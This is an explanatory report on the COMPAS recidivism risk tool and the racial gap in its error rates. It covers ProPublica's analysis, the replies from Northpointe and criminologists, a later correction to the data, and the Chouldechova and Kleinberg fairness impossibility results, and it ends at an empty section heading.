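# Adversarial debiasing of recidivism risk scores: the COMPAS error-rate gap between Black and White defendants and attempts to close it

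## The COMPAS tool and the ways a risk score can be wrong

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a person in the American criminal justice system is to offend again. Officials use its scores when they decide how closely to supervise someone, which treatment to offer and sometimes whether to release them. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that in Broward County, Florida, the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The records behind that finding became a standard test case for research on fairness in machine learning. Researchers have used them to test adversarial debiasing, which trains a risk model against an adversary, a second model that is trained to predict race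 from the risk score.

Tim Brennan, a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, in 1989. The first version of COMPAS dates from 1998. Brennan and Wells sold Northpointe to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, in 2011, and Northpointe has traded as equivant since a merger in 2017.

### From questionnaire to score

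A full assessment draws on 137 questions, none of which is about race. Defendants answer some, and the answers to the rest come from criminal records. The questions that Angwin and colleagues reproduced include whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the person agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal".

Most of the answers don't affect the main risk scores. They go into separate scales for "needs", such as unstable housing or trouble finding work, which caseworkers use to plan treatment. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general recidivism scale uses 25 items and the violent recidivism scale uses 28. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), the general scale is based mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and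 juvenile delinquency. The violent scale uses past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, problems with work and school, current age, and age at first arrest.

Each scale is a linear equation that multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Northpointe estimated the weights from past cases and treats them as a trade secret. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the cases for the general scale were presentence investigations and probation intakes, and the outcome was any misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years. A separate pretrial scale came from a sample of 2,831 felony defendants, which Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) traces to Kent County, Michigan. "Recidivism" here therefore means a new arrest or charge, so it leaves out crimes that never lead to one and includes arrests of innocent people.

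In the guide's reference data on 7,381 people, the weighted sum for the general scale ranges from −2.84 to 1.87. To make the sum easier to interpret, the software compares it with those of a norm group, a reference population of offenders, and reports which tenth of the group it falls in, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. The guide labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Below, "flagged" means a score of 5 or more, which corresponds to a weighted sum above −0.4 in the reference data.

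A COMPAS score ranks a defendant against a norm group, so it does not translate directly into a probability of offending. A cutoff of 5 flags roughly six in ten members of the norm group, regardless of how many go on to offend. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* warns that if the norm group consists of very violent offenders, a low violence score need not indicate a low risk of violence. Each agency chooses its norm group. The guide lists eight, divided by sex and correctional setting, so a man and a woman with identical weighted sums can receive different scores. The groups are not divided by race.

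New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied 16,303 probation cases from 2009 and found that the rearrest rate rose with each step up COMPAS's ten-point scale.

### What officials do with it

Northpointe designed COMPAS to support decisions about placement, supervision and case management, but judges also saw its scores. Angwin and colleagues describe Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, which showed a high risk of violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

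The leading case on this practice is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales, and the trial judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in refusing probation. The sentence included six years of confinement. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret and he could not check its accuracy, because it relied on group data and so denied him an individual sentence, and because it took account of his sex. He did not object on the basis of race. The court ruled against him but limited how judges may use the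 scores. They may consult a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long, or as the sole basis for deciding whether someone can be supervised safely. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions, including one that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

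Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. Staff completed 29,181 assessments between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The results guide which programmes prisoners enter, how closely agents supervise people in the community, and how agents respond to violations. The department's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 63,618 people under community supervision on June 30, 2025, including 28,351 at the high level, 21,162 at medium and 9,375 at low. These levels are based on COMPAS scores, though staff review them and can change the result.

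New York's parole board must give an individual reason whenever it denies release contrary to a person's risk scores, according to *Parole release decision-making*, a section of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations current to the end of 2024. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* identifies the state's tool as COMPAS and finds that commissioners' fears about public safety often contradicted it. Equivant's product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, offers both COMPAS and COMPAS-R, a shorter revision with a simpler points system, but it names no customers, so the extent of use in 2026 is uncertain.

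### Counting the errors

Whether a score treats two groups alike depends on what one counts. Suppose a county scores 100 people, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, and follows them for two years. For simplicity, everyone scores either 7 or 3, and only those who score 7 are flagged.

| | Flagged (score 7) | Not flagged (score 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, rearrested | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Group A, not rearrested | 9 | 16 | 25 |
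| Group B, rearrested | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Group B, not rearrested | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Among all 100 people, 40 have a new arrest, so the *base rate* is 40%. Of the 60 with no new arrest, 12 were flagged, a *false positive rate* (FPR) of 20%. Of the 40 with a new arrest, 12 were not flagged, a *false negative rate* (FNR) of 30%. Of the 40 people who were flagged, 28 have a new arrest, a *positive predictive value* (PPV) of 70%.

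The 12 wrongly flagged people affect both the FPR and the PPV. They are 20% of the people with no new arrest, which is the FPR, and 30% of the people with a flag, which makes the PPV 70%. The FPR matters to a defendant who will not be arrested again and wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged, while the PPV matters to a judge deciding how much to trust a defendant's flag.

Another measure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), needs no cutoff. Matching each of the 40 people who had a new arrest with each of the 60 who did not gives 2,400 pairs. In 1,344 of them (28 × 48), the person with the new arrest has the higher score. In another 912 the scores tie, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the studies from Michigan, New York and California collected in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*,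 the tool's risk scales have AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74.

The remaining measures compare the groups. *Calibration* requires that people with the same score be rearrested at the same rate in each group. The invented score is calibrated. Among people who score 7, 70% are rearrested in both group A (21 of 30) and group B (7 of 10), and among those who score 3, 20% are rearrested in both (4 of 20 and 8 of 40). Ten possible scores require ten such comparisons. If one group has more 9s and fewer 5s, its PPV can differ from the other group's even when each score is calibrated, because the PPV combines everyone who scores 5 or above.

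*Demographic parity* requires that the same share of each group be flagged, but here 60% of group A is flagged and 20% of group B. *Equalized odds* requires that both groups have the same FPR and the same FNR. The FPR is higher in group A, at 9 of 25 (36%) compared with 3 of 35 (about 9%) in group B. The FNR is higher in group B, at 53% compared with 16% in group A. In this report, "error-rate gap" means these differences, here 27 and 37 percentage points, when the groups are Black and White defendants. For these 100 people, a flag is equally reliable in both groups even though the error rates differ widely.

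In symbols, write Ŷ = 1 for a flag, Y = 1 for a new arrest, S for the score and G for the group. Each condition then says that a certain probability is the same whichever group G is:

- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G), for every score s.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G).
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

### Why leaving race out does not remove it

The table can come out this way without anyone entering a person's group. If the county flags everyone with three or more prior arrests, and 30 people in group A but only 10 in group B have such a record, the flag carries information about group. An observer who sees only the flag and guesses "A" for each flagged person and "B" for everyone else will be right 70 times out of 100, compared with 50 for blind guessing.

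Real inputs can stand in for race in the same way. Where police arrest Black residents at a higher rate than White residents, a count of prior arrests partly reflects race. Age carries information about race when defendants of one race are younger on average, and being younger can raise a score. The question about a jailed parent is a plainer case because, as Angwin and colleagues note, US prisons hold a disproportionate number of Black people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court raised a similar concern about family background and education, which a defendant may be unable to control. It also quoted a corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

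Brennan, the tool's co-creator, told Angwin and colleagues that the company had kept items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because it is hard to build a score without them. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said. Deleting one or two items would not be enough to remove the information about race, because several weak clues to race can add up to a strong one.

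### How a model learns its weights

Because COMPAS's weights are secret, outside researchers cannot retune it, so they train new models on the Broward County records. Such a model, called the predictor, starts with arbitrary weights on inputs such as age and prior arrests and uses them to calculate each person's probability *p* of a new arrest. A *loss* measures how wrong those probabilities are. A common choice is −ln *p* for a person who is arrested again and −ln(1 − *p*) for a person who is not, so a forecast of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 if an arrest follows and 1.20 if none does. The average over everyone is *L*. The *gradient* of *L* lists, for each weight, the rate at which *L* would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this with a new gradient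 until the loss stops falling. *L* does not take account of race or of how errors are distributed between groups. If a heavier weight on prior arrests lowers *L*, training will make it heavier, and any information about race in that input passes into the score.

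## What ProPublica measured and how its critics replied

At the request of ProPublica's reporters, the Broward County Sheriff's Office provided COMPAS scores for 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters excluded everyone scored at another stage, such as probation or parole, leaving 11,757 people. ProPublica's accompanying methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes how they determined who was later arrested again.

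### From court files to error rates

The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and linked them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Clerks' errors in names or birth dates sometimes produced false matches. The reporters found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They added jail and prison records to establish when each person had been free, and used the sheriff's classification of each person's race.

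ProPublica counted a new offence as recidivism if it led to a jail booking and came after the crime for which the person had been scored. It excluded traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. It used a two-year window because Northpointe's guide gives that as the period the score is meant to predict. It also took the cutoff of 5 from the guide, which notes that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones.

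The reporters then removed people with less than two years of follow-up, or meant to, and had 7,214 left. Of these, 6,150 were Black or White:

| | Flagged (5 to 10) | Not flagged (1 to 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, rearrested | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, not rearrested | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, rearrested | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, not rearrested | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants were flagged, a false positive rate of 44.8%, compared with 349 of 1,488 White defendants, or 23.5%. The false negative rate was 28.0% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for White defendants (461 of 966). The gap is about 21 percentage points in the false positive rate and 20 in the false negative rate. Both gaps favour White defendants, who were less likely to be flagged whether or not they were arrested again.

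The same counts give a PPV of 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for White defendants (505 of 854). When ProPublica said the tool was right 61% of the time, it was reporting the PPV for all 7,214 people. Counting low scores as well, 65% of forecasts came true.

Raising the cutoff does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica flagged only defendants who scored 8 or more, the FPR fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, a smaller difference in percentage points but a larger ratio. The violent recidivism score showed a similar pattern at the original cutoff, with an FPR of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants. It was also a much weaker predictor, as only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

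### The "45 percent more likely" result

Black defendants in the records had longer criminal histories and more rearrests on average, and either difference might explain their higher scores. ProPublica tried to separate these influences with a logistic regression, a model in which each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of a flag. The model covered 6,172 people whose scores the reporters could match to a specific criminal case. It controlled for sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor or a felony, and whether the person was rearrested within two years.

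With those held constant, being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a flag by about 1.61. ProPublica's published figure, "45 percent more likely", compares probabilities and applies only to a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no later arrest. The model gives such a man a 17.9% chance of a flag if he is White and 25.9% if he is Black, a 45% relative increase. The relative difference is smaller for people whom COMPAS usually flags. If the same man is under 25 and has three prior offences, his chance is 64% if he is White and 74% if he is Black, a 16% relative increase.

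The regression shows that race and flags are still correlated after these adjustments, but it can't show why. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but it does use inputs that the regression leaves out, such as drug involvement and criminal associates. The regression also groups 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds. If Black and White defendants differ in these respects, the differences will affect the coefficient for race.

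### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in 2016 with a 37-page paper by Dieterich, Mendoza and the tool's co-creator, Brennan. According to ProPublica, they called the error-rate gap a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when two groups have different distributions of scores. More Black defendants were rearrested, so an accurate tool would give more of them high scores, including some who would turn out not to be rearrested. They did not treat the gap as a mistake in ProPublica's counting.

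The critics calculated error rates among defendants with the same rating, as positive predictive value (PPV) does, because an official has to decide before knowing who will be arrested again. In ProPublica's table, 37% of Black defendants flagged as higher risk had no new arrest, compared with 41% of flagged White defendants. Among those rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants were rearrested, so by these figures COMPAS was if anything slightly lenient towards Black defendants.

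The company also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which is similar for the two groups, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for White defendants. This is weaker evidence than the PPV, because overall accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed rearrest as the same kind of error. COMPAS made 1,337 errors about Black defendants, of which 60% were false alarms, and 810 errors about White defendants, of which 43% were false alarms. ProPublica's complaint was that Black defendants were wrongly marked as risky much more often, which can happen even when the two groups have nearly the same overall error rate.

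### The criminologists' reply

A second reply came from outside the company, in Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (*Federal Probation*, September 2016). They argued that ProPublica had not tested for bias at all. They worried that a flawed study would discredit tools that might help reduce imprisonment, though they were not defending the use of risk scores at sentencing.

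The critics wrote that Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people already on probation or parole, while ProPublica's sample included only people awaiting trial. They also objected that ProPublica reduced a three-level rating to two levels and treated a higher average score for one group as a sign of bias. They said it ignored the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the professional guidelines under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes in different groups.

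They also disputed ProPublica's claim that the score worked differently for Black and White defendants. Using a model of time to rearrest, ProPublica had estimated that high-scoring White defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-scoring White defendants, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and Flores and colleagues replied that the threshold should have been far stricter with more than 10,000 defendants. Their own figures suggest another reason for caution, because high-scoring defendants were rearrested at almost the same rate in both groups, 75% for Black and 73% for White defendants. The ratio is lower for Black defendants mainly because more of those with low scores were rearrested, 35% compared with 29% for White defendants.

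Flores and colleagues ran the tests they thought ProPublica should have run, on 5,278 Black and White defendants from the published files. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for White defendants, with no significant difference. In a regression predicting rearrest, the odds were 45% higher for Black defendants than for White defendants of the same age and sex. Once the regression included the COMPAS score, the difference shrank to 9% and was no longer significant. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds by about the same proportion in both groups. They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

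The regressions are stronger evidence here than the AUCs. The AUC for Black defendants compares Black defendants only with one another. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score would leave that AUC unchanged (ignoring the ceiling at 10) but push many more of them over the cutoff. The regressions would reveal such a shift, because Black defendants would then be rearrested less often than White defendants with the same score. In the data, they were not rearrested less often.

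The gap that ProPublica reported remains in its critics' own analysis. Flores and colleagues recalculated the error rates in their own sample and found a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants, and a false negative rate of 28% and 50%, respectively. They recommended repeating the calculation with medium scores counted as low risk, which gave false positive rates of 14% and 5% and false negative rates of 62% and 80%. They described this as "a somewhat different pattern", but at both cutoffs Black defendants had the higher false positive rate and White defendants had the higher false negative rate.

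### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica stood by its findings in two articles addressed to Northpointe, and several of its points also answer the criminologists' objections. It had studied people awaiting trial because Broward County mainly uses the score on them. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the complaint about the cutoff by saying that counting only high scores makes the disparity larger, with Black defendants three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica conceded one error, overlapping time periods for four of the 10,985 people in the analysis of violent recidivism, but said that excluding them would change nothing.

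ProPublica's answer on base rates is less convincing. It pointed to likelihood ratios, which divide the share of rearrested people who were flagged with a higher score by the share of other people who were flagged. The ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite: 59% of flagged White defendants were rearrested, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag changes the odds of rearrest, and the odds before scoring were higher for Black defendants, at 1.06 to 1 compared with 0.65 to 1 for White defendants. Multiplying these odds by the ratios gives 1.70 to 1 for Black defendants and 1.45 to 1 for White defendants, or 63% and 59%.

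In its article for general readers, ProPublica argued more simply that COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of White defendants. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants, although only 51% were rearrested, and 35% of White defendants, although 39% were rearrested. But the same pattern appears in the previous section's invented county, where the score is perfectly calibrated, so it can't show that the COMPAS scores themselves were skewed.

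ProPublica's better argument was that fairness depends on whose point of view is considered. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be equally accurate for both groups and still be unfair: "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". The two sides mostly divided the same counts by different totals. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general be equal between them on both sides' measures.

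### An error in the file

Three years later, Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, plotted the dates on which the people in ProPublica's file had been scored. The criminal records stop on April 1, 2016, so anyone scored after April 1, 2014 lacked two full years of follow-up and should not have been in the file. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), he reported finding 998 such people, all of whom had been rearrested.

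ProPublica's data overstated the two-year recidivism rate because they included anyone who either had two years of follow-up or was rearrested within two years. Of two people scored in October 2014, one who was arrested again the following January would stay in the file, while one who was never arrested would be dropped for lack of follow-up. Removing the 998 people included only because they were rearrested lowers the rate from 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214) to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216).

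| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Rearrested among those not flagged | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

Correcting ProPublica's error does not change the FPR, which depends only on people who were not rearrested, because the error added none of them. The overall FNR falls only from 37.4% to 37.3%, because COMPAS had failed to flag 37.6% of the 998 extra people, almost the same share as among the other rearrested people. Barenstein found that the FNR within each racial group also stayed very similar, so ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction.

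The correction does undermine one of ProPublica's supporting arguments, that COMPAS underestimated how many White defendants would reoffend. Barenstein's rounded figures imply that the tool flagged about 32% of White defendants in the corrected file, slightly more than the 30% who were rearrested. It flagged about 57% of Black defendants, while 43% were rearrested, a larger excess than before the correction.

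Northpointe's case is weakened more, because it relies on the measures that the error distorted. In the corrected file, flags are correct 52% of the time across all defendants, down from 61%. The PPV gap between the groups widens from 4 points to 6. Flags are still more reliable for Black defendants, but their reliability is less equal than Northpointe's argument suggested. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem, so the rearrest rates in both replies are too high. The AUCs are largely unaffected.

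Most researchers have used the file as ProPublica published it. The stability of the FPR and FNR is somewhat reassuring, but only for COMPAS, whose scores Northpointe's formula had already set. A new model trained on the uncorrected file learns from data with too many rearrests. It will tend to overestimate everyone's risk, and with a 50% probability cutoff it will flag too many people.

### Recent re-analyses

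In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in PPV with a method that produces confidence intervals without assuming a particular distribution for the data. Using ProPublica's uncorrected file and the cutoff of 5, they estimated that the PPV was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants (95% confidence interval). When they searched subgroups by age and sex, Black men under 25 stood out, with a PPV significantly more than one percentage point above the White figure.

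That interval is probably too narrow. Their sample size of 2,174 counts only the flagged Black defendants, and the interval matches one calculated as if the White PPV were known exactly. The White PPV comes from only 854 flagged people, so its sampling error is larger. Allowing for both sampling errors gives a range of about 0 to 7.7 points, so the published file is only weak evidence that the PPVs differ. Barenstein's corrected figures give a range of roughly 2 to 10 points, which is better evidence of a real difference. Tang and colleagues present their result as evidence of bias affecting young Black men. However, a higher PPV means that a flag on a young Black man was more often followed by an arrest, whereas ProPublica counted false alarms.

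In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four new models on data from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. All four wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for White people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. This suggests that such gaps are not unique to Northpointe's formula. The study cites ProPublica's investigation but uses neither COMPAS scores nor the Broward County records, so it has no bearing on who was right about COMPAS.

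ProPublica's regression left open whether race itself affects the score. In a third study, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) took up this question by dividing the possible links between race and a high score into three kinds. In a direct effect, race by itself changes the score. In an indirect effect, race changes something else, such as a person's criminal record, which then changes the score. A spurious effect arises when a third factor, such as where a person lives, is linked to both race and the score.

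They used an algorithm that infers from the data which variables could cause which others, then used common sense to rule out some links, such as sex causing age. The resulting diagram for the Broward County records has no direct or indirect path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction. The spurious effect raises the chance of a score above 5 by 23 to 28 percentage points for African-American defendants compared with everyone else.

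This finding is less informative than it sounds. The share scoring above 5 differs between the two groups by 25 points. If a diagram gives race no influence on the score, all of that difference must count as spurious, and the estimate is just a range around it. The result therefore depends on the diagram, which Rho and colleagues inferred from heavily simplified data, with criminal history, for instance, reduced to "two or fewer" or "more than two" prior offences. If no path runs from race through criminal record to score, race also plays no part in who acquires a record. That is hard to accept where police arrest Black residents at a higher rate, and in the paper's own introductory example, judges treat the same conduct more strictly because of race.

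Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious link should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score and nobody outside the company knows everything that feeds into it. If the link ran through a defendant's zip code, for example, the score would treat people differently according to where they live, which is connected with their race. Rho and colleagues therefore do not offer the zero effects as a defence of COMPAS.

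## Why error rates differ when flags are about equally reliable

In ProPublica's figures, COMPAS's flags are about equally reliable for Black and White defendants, yet its error rates differ widely between them. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally reliable in both must make errors at different rates, whatever formula produces the flags.

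### How the base rate enters the false positive rate

Take a group of N people with base rate p. In this group pN people have a new arrest, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes p(1 − FNR)N correct flags. The other (1 − p)N people have no new arrest, and the tool flags a share FPR of them, which makes FPR(1 − p)N false alarms. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms on average. Therefore

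FPR(1 − p)N = p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any two-by-two table of flags and outcomes, so it holds for ProPublica's counts. It is useful for splitting the gap into parts. The base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

| | Black | White | Black ÷ White |
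|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| False alarms per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS flagged, 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| FPR (product of the three) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates is the largest factor. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants pulls the other way.

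Suppose COMPAS had the same PPV of 0.61 and the same FNR of 0.38 in both groups. The last two factors would be 0.64 and 0.62 for both groups, and only the odds of a new arrest would differ. The FPR would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The two groups' FPRs could be equal only if the tool raised no false alarms or flagged nobody who was later arrested.

Conversely, equal error rates would make flags less reliable for White defendants than for Black defendants. Across the two groups together, COMPAS's FPR and FNR are both about 35%. If each group had those rates, 66% of flagged Black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 55% of flagged White defendants. Northpointe could then object that a flag meant something different for each race. Barenstein's correction to ProPublica's file lowers both base rates but does not ease the conflict, because the ratio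 of Black to White defendants' odds of a new arrest rises from 1.63 to 1.73.

Chouldechova describes three ways to tune a tool within these limits. A designer can keep the PPVs equal and equalize the FPRs, which leaves the FNRs different; keep the PPVs equal and equalize the FNRs, which leaves the FPRs different; or equalize both error rates and let the PPVs differ. Under the first option, bringing the Black FPR down to the White level at a PPV of 59% would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to a new arrest, compared with 28% now. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPVs differ may be preferable, at least in some cases, and notes that a separate cutoff for each group could achieve this.

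### The same conflict without a cutoff

A cutoff discards information, so one might hope that the full range of scores could satisfy both sides. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in general it cannot. They treat a score as a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who score 0.7, 70% have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
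- Balance for the negative class: people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal FPRs and equal FNRs. According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

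The reason lies in what calibration does to a group's average. Ten people who score 0.7 add 7 to the group's total score, and seven of them have a new arrest. Adding up every score in this way, the total equals the number of people with a new arrest, so the average score equals the base rate p. Write x for the average score among people with no new arrest and y for the average among people with one. Then

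(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Balance requires both groups to have the same x and the same y. If p differs between the groups, the only values that satisfy the equation for both are x = 0 and y = 1. This means perfect prediction, where everyone without a new arrest scores 0 and everyone with one scores 1. If p is the same in both groups, their equations are identical and the conflict disappears. A tool could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as a score, but those scores would not be useful to a judge.

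In the invented county of 100 people, the score is calibrated if a 7 means a 70% risk of a new arrest and a 3 means a 20% risk. Among people with no new arrest, the average predicted risk is 38% in group A and 24% in group B. Among people with a new arrest, it is 62% in group A and 43% in group B. Group A's averages are higher because its base rate is higher.

A second theorem shows that a score can almost satisfy the three conditions only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. Neither is true in Broward County, where the base rates differ by 12 points and the AUC is about 0.70. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

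### Equal errors or equal shares flagged

Adversarial methods can aim at demographic parity or at equalized odds, and these two goals also conflict. Write TPR (true positive rate) for 1 − FNR, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flags. The share of a whole group that it flags is

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one group's q from the other's leaves

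difference in shares flagged = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates).

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero. This happens only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the tool flags people with and without a new arrest equally often, as random flagging would.

How much equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity depends on how accurate the tool is. If the false positive and false negative rates are both about 35% in each group, TPR − FPR is 0.30. Multiplying that by the 12-point difference in base rates gives a 3.6-point difference in the shares flagged, compared with COMPAS's actual difference of 24 points. At this level of accuracy, a tool with equalized odds would therefore come fairly close to demographic parity, while a more accurate one would be further from it. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*,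 prove that under equalized odds the difference in shares flagged can never exceed the difference in base rates, which is the difference a perfect predictor would produce.

Demographic parity also limits accuracy. If a tool flags the same share of both groups but the groups are rearrested at different rates, the share flagged can't match the share rearrested in both. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that the two groups' overall error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their rearrest rates, which is 12 percentage points in Broward County. That minimum hardly constrains a tool like COMPAS, which is wrong about roughly a third of each group, but it would rule out a nearly perfect tool.

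*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) presents the conflict as a graph, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. If a tool flags 45% of a group, the combinations of FPR and TPR that produce that share lie on a straight line. The line slopes downwards because, when the number of flags is fixed, flagging more people who reoffend means flagging fewer who don't. Its slope is −(1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate. For Broward's base rates, the slope is about −0.94 for Black defendants and −1.54 for White defendants.

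The two lines have different slopes, so they cross only once. They cross where FPR and TPR are both 45%, because flagging 45% of each group at random would produce those rates in both groups. That point is on the diagonal where TPR equals FPR, which represents guessing. A useful tool operates above the diagonal, where the lines are apart and no single combination of FPR and TPR gives both groups the same share of flags.

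Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, want officials to check base rates before they rely on demographic parity. In their invented example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers are reliable payers. A bank preselects 30% of each group for a mortgage and finds 70% of the reliable payers in each. Because the base rates differ, the bank wrongly selects 10% of the unreliable experienced workers and 26% of the unreliable young ones. Comparing only the shares selected would not reveal this difference. Bargh and colleagues note that the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends demographic parity without explicitly mentioning error rates.

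### What an error-rate gap is evidence of

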